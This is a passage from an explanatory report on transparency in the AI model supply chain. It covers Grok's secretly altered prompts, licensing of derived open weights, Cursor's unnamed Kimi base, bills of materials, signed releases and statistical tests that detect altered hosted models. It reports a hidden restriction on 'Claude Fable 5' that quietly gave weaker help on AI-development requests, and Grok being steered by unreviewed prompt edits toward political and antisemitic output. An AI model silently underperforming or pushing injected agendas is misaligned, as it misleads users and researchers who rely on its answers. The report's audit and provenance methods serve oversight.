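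In *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, credits xAI with regularly publishing the full prompts for its chatbot Grok. These include text that xAI adds before API customers' requests, so even an official endpoint can add a prompt. The institute found no such transparency at Google DeepMind or Meta.

### The Grok incidents of 2025

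xAI began publishing its prompts after a scandal. On May 14, 2025, Grok's account on the social network X started inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. VentureBeat reproduced the company's explanation: at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process.

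The company promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not identify the person responsible, release the altered wording or explain how the change got past the reviewers.

This was the second such incident in three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that in February Grok had briefly censored sources saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt.

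DiResta, who studies online manipulation, called for companies to disclose manual adjustments made in response to news or executive decisions. She thought xAI's promise might help, or might be "transparency theater" that would end as soon as it embarrassed Musk. xAI still had a public repository of prompts in September 2026, but events in July 2025 had already shown that it was incomplete.

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a public instruction telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By July 8 Grok was posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. Because the instruction was public, Czopek (2025) could point to it on July 10 in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* without waiting for the company's explanation.

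When that explanation came, it blamed a prompt with different wording, about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that this wording was missing from the published history, which meant outsiders had been studying an incomplete record. He attributed the omission to xAI's manual updates and suggested that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

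### The dispute over secrecy

A revealing dispute about hidden changes involved a developer, but its lessons apply equally to intermediaries. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed an invisible restriction in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document. Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with requests involving cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user. Researchers objected within hours, and the next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

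Anthropic had a serious reason for hiding the safeguard. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard. They can reword a request until the warning disappears, so the company has to make the safeguard robust before release. It can target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and block fewer innocent requests. The clinic's host could make the same argument about its medical filter, because a list of blocked phrases would help someone seeking overdose instructions get around the filter.

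Intermediaries also have commercial reasons to withhold information. A host may spend months refining a prompt that a competitor could easily copy if it were disclosed. An aggregator that names its suppliers risks losing customers to them, and its contracts may forbid the disclosure.

One argument against secrecy is that it keeps users from looking for help elsewhere. Critics of Fable 5 argued that users should either get what they ask for or be told that they won't. A nurse who gets a refusal can consult a colleague, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer has no reason to. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic, but that average understates the effect on people who build AI systems, because the restriction targeted their requests.

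Secrecy also makes bias harder to detect. An added prompt can change how a model describes different groups of people, and Grok's users could not see the instruction behind its sudden references to South Africa. Secrecy can mislead researchers too. Anyone measuring how well Fable 5 could help to build AI would have tested the weakened answers and underestimated the model. Researchers who use shadow APIs similarly risk publishing results about the wrong model.

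These arguments justify less secrecy than companies often want. The need to hide a filter's exact rules does not justify hiding the fact that it acted. Anthropic now tells users about each switch but describes the blocked subjects only in broad terms. It also charges for some refused requests, which makes probing its safeguards more expensive, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks. Honest users may therefore pay for mistaken refusals, and Anthropic warned that they might see more false alarms while it refined the visible version.

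The trade-secret argument is weaker for prompts than for training data. When Willison asked Claude for the tool descriptions that Anthropic had not published, it listed them. A competitor can often extract a hidden prompt the same way, although the model's copy may contain errors. A few questions won't reveal a billion tokens of training text.

An aggregator could give customers a permanent code name for each host and show auditors the real names. Customers would then at least know when the host changes, but a clinic that sends patients' details also needs to know which companies can read them.

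### Disclosing a prompt's purpose but not its text

A host could compromise by describing its prompt's purpose and keeping the wording private, but the description could miss changes or specific rules, as the cases above show. xAI could have described Grok's prompt as encouraging truthful answers both before and after the May 14 change. Readers would not have learned of the change, and the people responsible for updating the description might not have known about it either. Similarly, "promotes safe and concise answers" would fairly summarize the Opus 4.7 prompt but omit the rule about diet and exercise.

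Describing a change by its well-meant purpose can also hide a harmful effect. A host could truthfully say that telling a model to decline questions it can't answer "encourages caution", even though that instruction may have lowered Opus's accuracy in the pilot by Wu and colleagues.

The compromise is workable if the host adds three things:

- **Effects:** a list of every instruction that can change the substance of an answer, such as when to refuse or which products to recommend
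- **A fingerprint:** a short code calculated from the prompt's text, which changes if anyone alters a single character
- **An independent reader:** an auditor who has the text and can check that the description is fair

The host's software should calculate the fingerprint from the prompt actually in use. If xAI had published one automatically, outsiders would have seen on May 14 that the prompt had changed, but not how. A fingerprint that an employee updates by hand would have the same weakness as xAI's repository. A fingerprint also doesn't guarantee that the host used the prompt it describes. Even the signed records that Guan proposes would not prove that there was no hidden prompt.

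### Do people read disclosures?

Most people don't read the fine print. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement. Most of those read only a small part of it. The study concerned software licences rather than AI, but there is little reason to expect nurses to read quantization notices more often.

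A disclosure can still protect people who never read it if a few experts do. Almost nobody who used Fable 5 will have read all 319 pages of its safety document, yet a handful of readers found one paragraph and Anthropic changed its policy within about a day. Journalists and programmers did similar work with Grok's prompts. But these products were famous, and an alarming fact published by a small host can go unnoticed for years.

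Customers would be better served by a record that software can read. A clinic-software firm, for example, could program its application to reject any answer whose record shows the wrong precision or an unexpected prompt fingerprint, so no one would have to remember to check. The record will reach more customers if it comes with every answer by default than if they have to know about it and request it.

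### A completed disclosure for the clinic's host

The middle column below shows what the host might disclose to the firm, and the last column gives a vague alternative. The figures and details are invented, like the example.

| Fact | Full disclosure | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer's 70-billion-weight model, with its exact version and a link to the original weights | "A leading open model" |
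| Host | Registered company name; servers in Ireland | "Trusted infrastructure" |
| Precision | 4-bit, made with AWQ; the developer published 16-bit weights | "Optimised for speed" |
| Settings | Temperature 0.3 unless the customer changes it; answers stop at 1,000 tokens; developer's current chat template | "Tuned for reliability" |
| System prompt | 1,500 tokens before every request; tells the model to be brief, recommend seeing a doctor and decline if unsure of a dose; fingerprint in each response; text available to auditors | "Guidance for healthcare" |
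| Filters | Block questions about overdoses and remove opioid doses from answers; each response reports when a filter has acted | "Industry-standard safeguards" |
| Fine-tuning | 1 billion tokens of medical questions and answers; no customer conversations | "Enhanced medical knowledge" |
| Fallback models | None; the request fails if the model is unavailable | "Built for high availability" |
| Evaluations | Dose questions: 273 of 300 correct before the changes, 264 after. Harmful requests: 282 of 300 refused before, 243 after | "Rigorously tested" |
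| Date | All changes in use since November 2, 2026; 14 days' notice of the next one | "Continuously improved" |

The firm could act on the full version immediately. The drop in correct doses, from 91% to 88%, is small enough to be chance, but the drop in refusals, from 94% to 81%, is too large for that, so the firm might ask for a 16-bit copy or add its own safety check. It could also use the filter reports to show nurses a message: "A filter removed a dose from this answer. Check your drug reference."

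The vague version contains no obvious lie. It describes the 4-bit weights as "optimised for speed" and an instruction to withhold uncertain doses as "guidance for healthcare", and it uses "rigorously tested" to refer to a test that the altered model did badly on. The host could also cut the weights to 2 bits, rewrite the prompt and retrain the model without having to change a word of this description.

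## Keeping records as open weights are copied and converted

The clinic's host can disclose its exact base model only if it knows where the weights came from. That is easy to know if it downloaded them from the developer. But people constantly copy, compress, retrain and combine open weights, so a host may start with weights that several strangers modified and documented poorly.

Most copying and converting of open weights happens on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, a website where anyone can publish and download models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models there. Each model has a page with the weight files, labels that software can read and usually a model card, in which the publisher describes the model. Publishers fill in the labels themselves, including one that names the base model they started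 from.

The labels let researchers draw family trees of models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. But only 7% of downloads go to models two or more derivations away from an original, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

### From the developer's release to a host

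Suppose other people also build on the 70-billion-weight model behind the clinic's assistant. One uploads a 4-bit copy, another publishes a fine-tuned version, a third merges that version with other models, and a hosting company sells access to the merged model.

The record can be incomplete even before anyone copies or converts a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, 425 stated a licence, 376 had some safety information and 106 mentioned an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Safety sections often warned that the model might produce harmful content but didn't describe any test.

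Within this group, a model's popularity did not predict how thorough its documentation was. But *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better model cards than the 1,000 least-downloaded.

A person who uploads a 4-bit copy of a model creates a new page with its own name and model card. The base-model label can link to the developer's page, but it doesn't identify which version of the files the copy came from. If the developer later repairs the chat template, the copy keeps the faulty one. The uploader may also omit the quantization method, even though the method can greatly affect the model's refusals.

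Fine-tuning usually shortens the documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was about twice as long as its child's on average, and that about 30% of derivative models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Copying the parent's whole card could mislead users, because its safety results describe the weights before fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model that refuses far fewer harmful requests could then be published with the original's reassuring scores.

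Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, so one model can inherit terms from many licences. In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a Llama merge whose page lists three parents. They followed the links further back and found 19 ancestors, including one whose licence forbids commercial use. A host that read only the merged model's page would have missed that restriction.

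Han and colleagues also measured how often licence information disappears, using 908,449 models with at least one declared parent or child. The table includes adapters, small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour when loaded alongside it.

| Type of derivation | Parents with no licence | Children with no licence | Restrictive licence replaced by a permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|
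| Quantization | 22.0% | 29.7% | 4.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.2% | 25.9% | 8.1% |
| Merging | 35.9% | 62.5% | 3.0% |
| Adapter | 4.5% | 56.7% | 1.6% |

Quantization loses the fewest records, perhaps because many uploaders use tools that copy the labels. Fine-tuners most often replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one. Han and colleagues suspect that people who have put money and private data into training come to see the result as entirely their own.

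At the end of the chain, the host lists the merged model under a name it chooses. Its customers don't see the hub page, the model card or the licence unless the host links to them.

These figures measure documentation, and a missing label is not in itself a breach. The uploader may have assumed that the parent's licence still applied, and many uploads are experiments that hardly anyone uses. Han and colleagues describe their rules as a guide for human auditors rather than a legal judgement. Their method also follows only declared links, so it misses any model whose publisher hid its origin.

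Still, the gaps are too common to blame on a few careless people. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one missing or incorrect entry in an important field.

### Rebuilding a missing record

Software can fill in some of the gaps. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that publishers had left more than half of the licence and derivation-method fields empty. But most models include a configuration file, because the usual software can't load the weights without one. Fine-tuning and quantization tend to add or remove particular settings in this file. For example, a quantized copy often gains settings for its number format.

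The researchers trained a program to predict missing fields from the names of these settings and the page's other labels. It identified the model type correctly 97.7% of the time. After it filled in missing derivation methods, the number of chains they could trace rose from 31,795 to 131,788.

Predicting a model's licence is useful for finding models that need a closer look, but a licence is permission from whoever holds the rights. A program's guess that a model is probably under Apache 2.0 doesn't give anyone permission to use it.

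### Licences that already require notice

Some licences require people to disclose changes, whatever the local AI law says. The Apache License 2.0, which 223 of the 500 models in Chae and colleagues' sample used, lets anyone modify and sell the work. Anyone who distributes a modified version must include the licence, keep the existing notices and state prominently in each changed file that they changed it. Weight files aren't ordinary text, but common formats have a header that can hold a note such as "converted from 16 bits to 4". The licence doesn't require the note to explain the change or its effects.

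Under Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 and later Llama models, anyone who uses Llama or its output to create or improve another model, and then distributes that model or makes it available, must begin its name with "Llama". They must also display "Built with Llama" on a related website, interface or document. A host that fine-tuned Llama and sold the result as "MedAssist 70B" would break the naming requirement.

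Moonshot introduced its attribution clause with Kimi K2 in July 2025, as a paragraph added to the short, permissive MIT licence (quoted in Willison, 2026). The clause applies to commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. These products must prominently display "Kimi K2" in their user interface, even if they use a derivative of the model.

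Whether these duties help the clinic depends on whether they cover a company that sells answers and keeps the weights to itself:

| Licence | Main notice duty | Covers a host that keeps the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Include the copyright notice and licence text with every copy | Probably not, because the host passes on no copy |
| Apache 2.0 | The same, and mark changed files | Probably not, for the same reason |
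| Llama 3.1 and later | Begin a derived model's name with "Llama"; display "Built with Llama" | Yes |
| Google's Gemma terms | Give recipients the terms; mark changed files | Yes, because the terms count a hosted service as distribution |
| Kimi K2 | Display "Kimi K2" in the interface | Yes, if the product is large enough |

If the clinic's model is under Apache 2.0, its host can fine-tune and quantize it without marking the changes. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 models they studied used permissive licences such as Apache and MIT. Licences therefore leave a large gap in the record where customers can no longer see the files.

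Compliance is poor even where the duties clearly apply. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 4,077 models labelled with the permissive MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licences, 95.8% lacked the full licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. By comparison, 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the study had both.

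Applications rarely keep notices either. Only 5.75% of those that used a properly documented model kept its notice. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit by some of the same researchers, found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

Some of these may not be violations. An application may contain only a model's name and download the weights when somebody runs it, so its developer has arguably distributed no copy. Developers may also put their own code under a permissive licence while the model keeps its original terms, provided that users receive those terms. The researchers answer that a model is a component like any other, and that courts have enforced open-source conditions on components. The figures are stronger evidence that information disappears than that a third of these developers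 broke the law.

The licences may also be harder to enforce than they look. Chae and colleagues note that open-source licences rest on copyright, and that courts have not settled whether anyone can hold copyright in weights that a training program calculated. Without copyright, a developer would need to show that the user accepted a contract, and American courts are sceptical of terms that users were never clearly shown.

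The Apache licence grants broad rights to use a work, which leaves little room for a use policy published beside it to forbid some uses. Alibaba's Qwen models are mostly under Apache 2.0, and their cards don't mention the company's usage policy. A host could comply with everything on a Qwen model's page without learning that the policy exists.

### Two open re-releases of DeepSeek-R1

Some companies describe their changes well even though no licence requires it. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025. The model often refused questions about subjects censored in China or repeated the government's position.

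In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published a retrained version, R1 1776. It disclosed that human experts had identified about 300 censored topics, which it used to collect 40,000 prompts in several languages for the new training. It also reported tests in which the new model answered questions on these topics and reasoned about as well as the original.

Microsoft published its own version, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. According to the model card, Microsoft used about 350,000 examples on topics with reported bias and 110,000 on safety. The card also compares the result with R1 and R1 1776.

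Both companies referred to the original model in the new model's name, although the MIT licence doesn't require this. They also published their weights, so a critic who suspected that Perplexity had replaced one political slant with another could ask the original and altered models the same questions. Neither company released all of its training data, which limits how well outsiders can explain any differences they find.

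### Composer and its undisclosed base

Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing Composer 2*, attributes the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run" but doesn't name the model that this training started from.

A developer named Fynn found out within hours. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer and read the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in a request. In that identifier, "kimi-k2p5" stands for Kimi K2.5 and "rl" for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. The internal name still identified the base model, which was missing only from what customers saw.

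Cursor quickly confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger said the company should have mentioned Kimi in the original post. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Sasha Rush of Cursor names Kimi K2.5 as the base and thanks its developers. Cursor later named the same base on its page about Composer 2.5.

It is less clear whether Cursor broke the licence. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on the company's forum, a user quoted the attribution clause and asked why Cursor had not followed it. Cursor had announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue exceeded $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month, well above the $20 million monthly threshold. If the user read the clause correctly, Cursor should have shown the model's name in the interface, and a mention in a technical report would not be enough.

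In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, however, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the company used Kimi through Fireworks, a host, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Such a partnership can have its own terms, which may replace the public licence. Moonshot had the right to complain and evidently didn't want to. But customers don't learn what they are using from a private agreement between Moonshot, Fireworks and Cursor.

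Cursor could argue that the base model, Kimi, had become a minor part of Composer 2. According to VentureBeat, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into Kimi and the rest into Cursor's own training. On Cursor's own test of programming tasks, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor. A programmer might reasonably care about that result and not about which model Composer 2 was built on.

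Some customers need to know which model a product was built on. A government department may have rules about Chinese models, and a security team may want to test for weaknesses that researchers have already found in Kimi. The customers' case for disclosure is stronger than the case against it, because naming Kimi as the base would have taken one sentence and revealed nothing about how Cursor trained its model.

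If Robinson is right that a quarter of the compute came from Kimi, Cursor used three times as much compute as the original training did. That is nine times the European Commission's one-third threshold, so if Cursor offers Composer in the EU, it is very probably the provider of a new general-purpose model and would have to document its own training.

### Bills of materials

Ordinary software has a similar problem, since one program can contain hundreds of components written by strangers. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reviews research that includes a proposal to protect models with the same tools that protect software packages. Ajibode and colleagues explain that package managers such as npm require a file that lists each component and version, and use it to install them. Model hubs, however, currently rely mostly on publishers to type in the information.

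A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components and their versions, suppliers and licences. When researchers found a serious flaw in the logging component Log4j in 2021, companies that had these lists could search them for affected programs, while others had to inspect each program or ask their suppliers.

An AI bill of materials adds the base model, training data, licence, known limitations and test results. If the developer of the clinic's model found false drug doses in the model's training text, every host with a good bill of materials could find out whether it was running a model derived from it.

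Erfan and colleagues tested how well this would work today. They used a free tool from the security organisation OWASP to generate a bill from the Hugging Face page of each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool also scored each bill's completeness out of 100. The average was 54.3 and the best was 68.7.

| Field | Bills that contained it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
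| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The tool probably scored intended use at zero because it failed to recognise what publishers had written, since many model cards have a section on it. The low figure for safety may have a similar cause, since Chae and colleagues found safety information in three-quarters of their sample of much more popular models, mainly by searching for keywords. Better tools would therefore raise the scores somewhat without any new information, but they couldn't supply a licence or test result that the publisher had left out.

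An AI bill of materials can also look complete while containing little information. Almost every bill had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A customer who asks a host for a bill should therefore specify the fields it needs.

### Signed releases

A bill of materials can be false, and somebody can replace a file after its publisher has described it. Software publishers guard against replacement with hashes and signatures. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so a changed file has a different hash. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

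The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. It works as follows:

1. The tool calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the tokenizer and the configuration.
2. It puts the hashes in a list and signs the list.
3. The person who downloads the model calculates the hashes again and compares them with the signed list.

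The check covers the whole folder, so it would detect changes to the chat template as well as the weights. An altered chat template can do as much damage as altered weights. Publishers can also sign through Sigstore, a free service that links a signature to an account, such as an email address, and records it in a public log.

A signature proves who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. If a stranger signs a 4-bit copy of the clinic's model, the signature shows that the copy came from that stranger, but not that they made it from the developer's weights.

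### Build provenance and reproducible builds

Build provenance is designed to fill that gap. A build turns source code into the program that people run. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for recording how a program was built. The record identifies the source, the build system, the settings and the hash of the finished program. At level 1 the record only has to exist. At level 2 a hosted build service signs it, and at level 3 the service also prevents the people running a build from tampering with the record or stealing the signing key.

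The same approach suits quantization well. The record would contain the hash of the 16-bit weights, the conversion program and its version, any sample text used to choose the rounding, and the hash of the 4-bit result. A hub could run conversions on its own computers and sign the records, so that users would have to trust the hub rather than an unknown uploader. Researchers have built similar systems for training. One, AIBoMGen, described by Erfan and colleagues, produces a signed bill of materials during training that includes hashes of the datasets and the finished model.

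Reproducible builds require less trust. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Several people can then build a program independently and compare hashes. If the published version doesn't match theirs, somebody has changed it or left something out of the instructions.

Nobody could realistically check a large model's original training this way, because it would take all of the original data and computing power. Even then, the result would probably differ slightly, because chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

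Outsiders could check quantization more thoroughly than any other step between the developer and the host. Converting a 70-billion-weight model takes hours rather than months, and simple rounding gives the same result every time. An auditor repeating an AWQ conversion would also need the same sample text and software. Small differences between chips may alter a few values, but the auditor could still check that nearly all the weights match.

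Developers could avoid much of this work by publishing and signing their own compressed copies. Some already release models in compact formats. Willison says Kimi K3, published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and takes up 1.56 terabytes. That is about 4.5 bits per weight, so for K3 the label "4-bit" may describe the original rather than a change made by an intermediary. Records therefore need to state the precision before and after each step.

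### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of these practices compulsory for products with software in them. Its main duties fall on manufacturers, which develop such products, or have them developed, and sell them under their own names. Manufacturers must assess security risks, check components from others, fix vulnerabilities and keep a bill of materials that covers at least the product's direct components, though they don't have to publish it. Since September 11, 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties apply from December 11, 2027.

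The Act gives lighter duties to open-source stewards, which are organisations that provide sustained support for free software intended for commercial use but aren't its manufacturers. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities can't fine it for breaking these rules. The PyTorch Foundation, which supports the vLLM serving program, is a likely example. Volunteers who publish free software without any commercial activity have no duties, so the Act doesn't cover somebody who uploads a 4-bit model as a hobby. Hosting open-source files on a public hub doesn't by itself count as selling them.

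If clinics install the firm's assistant on their computers, the firm is probably a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. But the Act doesn't cover products that fall under the EU's medical device rules, which have their own safety requirements. It would probably cover a version that drafts appointment letters, but might not cover one that checks doses.

The Act probably doesn't cover the clinic's host as part of the firm's product. It covers remote computing only if the product needs it to work and the manufacturer either designed it or took responsibility for its design. Here, the host designed a general service for many customers. If so, the firm could produce an acceptable bill of materials that lists every library in its application but omits the model that writes the answers.

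It's also unclear whether the Act covers weights, because it defines software as computer code and weights are numbers that code uses. A regulator could reasonably argue that the two should be treated together because a model is useless without its code, but a developer could reply that it published a data file. In any case, the Act is about cybersecurity, so it wouldn't necessarily treat lower accuracy or fewer refusals as a vulnerability.

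### Where the software analogy breaks down

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) argue in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that the usual tools leave gaps in verifying AI systems, tracking their versions, noticing their failures and tracing their origins. An incompatible software component often causes an error message, but they point out that AI systems tend to get worse silently.

A hash can verify a copy of a program because legitimate copies are identical. Quantizing a model to 4 bits changes the file by design, so its hash won't match anything the developer signed. A harmless conversion to another file format also changes the hash. The check therefore fails for a careful 8-bit copy just as it does for one that somebody has retrained to give dangerous advice. Only a signed record of the conversion can link the new file to the old one.

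Hashes also don't record how a model behaves. The vLLM bug that disrupted Kimi K2's tool calls left the weights intact, so they would have passed a signature check. A full record therefore has to include the serving program and its version, and that program has components of its own. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects used to build and run AI systems and found that they depended on 11,508 packages in total.

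An 8-bit copy of a model has a completely different hash from the original but may score almost the same on every test. A customer should treat a changed hash as a reason to repeat its tests, even if the host says the change was small.

The last difficulty, and the most serious for the clinic, is that the firm receives only answers, whereas people who install software have the file and can check it themselves. The host could publish a valid signed record for one model and run another, and no calculation on the firm's computers would reveal this. Signing each response would at least commit the host to a claim about which model it had used, but the claim could still be false.

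The analogy works much better for companies that hold the files. A host can check a developer's signature before loading a model, reject a copy that has no conversion record, and search its bills of materials when somebody reports a flaw. These checks would prevent many honest mistakes, which are probably more common than fraud.

### A provenance record for the clinic's model

The record below covers the model from the developer's release to the version that the clinic's host put into service on November 2, 2026. In this example, the developer released the model under Apache 2.0 and signed the release. The details are invented, and the hashes are shortened to four characters.

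| Step | Starting point | What happened | Result | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Developer's May 2026 release | Host checked the signature and kept the licence and notices | 16-bit weights, 140 GB, hash 7c1e | Anyone with the public files |
| Fine-tuning | 7c1e | 1 billion tokens of medical questions and answers, data hash 52ab; training program and settings recorded | 16-bit weights, 140 GB, hash b093 | An auditor can inspect the data and logs, but probably can't reproduce the exact file |
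| Quantization | b093 | AWQ at 4 bits; program version and sample text recorded | 4-bit weights, about 36 GB, hash e6d4 | An auditor can repeat the conversion |
| Assembly | e6d4 | Host added the chat template, settings, 1,500-token prompt, filter rules and serving program, each with a version or hash | Service version 2026-11-02 | An auditor can compare the files |
| Testing | Service version 2026-11-02 | Host ran 300 dose questions and 300 harmful requests | 264 correct doses; 243 refusals | The firm can run similar tests |
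| Operation | Service version 2026-11-02 | Host answers the firm's requests | A version name in each response | Nobody can confirm it from this record alone |

Each step starts from the previous step's result, so a missing step would be obvious. If the host switched to a 2-bit copy, the quantization row would need a new hash and the service would need a new version name, so the firm would know to repeat its tests.

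The host should keep old model files for as long as a clinic might question an answer. If a nurse reports in March that the assistant suggested a dangerous dose in November, no one can rerun the November version from hashes alone.

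## Testing whether a served model matches the original

The host's records can't prove which model answered a nurse's question, but the clinic-software firm can test the service by sending the same questions to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the answers. Some published tests cost less than a dollar per host.

The firm can compare the service with the developer's original to see the combined effect of everything the host has changed, or with the host's own description to check whether that description is true. The clinic's host could fail a comparison with the original even if it had disclosed all four of its changes.

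### The procedure

The steps are much the same whichever statistic the tester uses:

1. Choose a reference. For an open-weight model, this can be the developer's weights on a rented computer. For a model with secret weights, it has to be the official endpoint.
2. Fix the settings. Both sides need the same temperature, length limit, chat template and system prompt. A customer of an aggregator should also restrict the test to one named host.
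3. Collect the samples. Send the same prompts to both sides over the same few days and keep every raw response.
4. Compare the samples, using a statistic and a pass mark chosen in advance.
5. Repeat the test on another day, and test the reference against itself to see how much difference chance produces.
6. Interpret the result. List the innocent explanations for any difference and ask the host about them before accusing it of anything.

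Testers need a separate rule for failed requests. In their study of 20 resellers, Wu and colleagues did not count timeouts and unreadable responses as wrong answers, because a slow server doesn't mean the model is weak. They also never replaced a completed answer with a retry, since that would have given some services a second attempt.

A tester has to compare many answers statistically, because even an unaltered model may return different text when another company serves it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of two models, with the software always picking the most likely token. The services' answers never matched the local ones exactly, probably because of differences in chips and software.

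Two figures describe how good a statistical test is. The false-alarm rate, which many testers set at 5%, is how often the test flags a host that has changed nothing. Power is how often it flags a host that has changed the model.

### Comparing distributions of answers

A model can answer the same question in many ways, some more often than others. Quantizing or fine-tuning it shifts those frequencies, even if each answer still looks reasonable. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) introduced a way to detect such shifts from text alone.

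Their test collects about 10 answers per prompt from each side. It takes the answers in pairs, counts the positions at which both have the same character or token, and calculates:

difference = agreement within the reference's answers + agreement within the host's answers − 2 × agreement between the two sets

Suppose two answers from the reference match at 30 positions on average, as do two from the host, but an answer from the reference matches one from the host at only 24. The difference is 30 + 30 − (2 × 24) = 12. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate the difference. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference of 12 or more, the test flags the host.

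In simulations with various alterations, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It detected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B every time, but an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The clinic's host fine-tuned on far more text, so the test would probably detect this training even from answers unrelated to medicine.

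In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving four Llama models and flagged 11 as not matching the original. The result established that hosts of the same open weights could differ measurably, but it does not show how any of those companies serves models today.

The rank-based uniformity test needs fewer paid requests but more computing by the tester. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 prompts to the host once and to a local copy of the model 100 times. They then use the local copy to score every answer by where each of its tokens ranks among the model's likely next tokens. If the host runs the same model, its answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores.

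The test converts each position to a fraction between 0 and 1, sorts the fractions and measures how unevenly they are spread, using the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Here n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest fraction. With four prompts, evenly spaced fractions of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give a value of 0.02. Fractions of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38, because all the host's answers are less typical than the middle local answer.

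Zhu and colleagues tried the test on hosts that substituted between none and all of their answers. Averaged over that range, its power was 39% to 64% against 4-bit copies of three small models, 5% to 13% against 8-bit copies, and 86% to 90% against hidden prompts designed to remove a model's safeguards.

A trivial formatting difference can distort the result of a test that compares characters. When Zhu and colleagues applied the equality test to a Mistral model on Hugging Face's own service, it reported a difference in every trial. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, the test reported a difference in only 21% of trials.

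### Average and extreme differences

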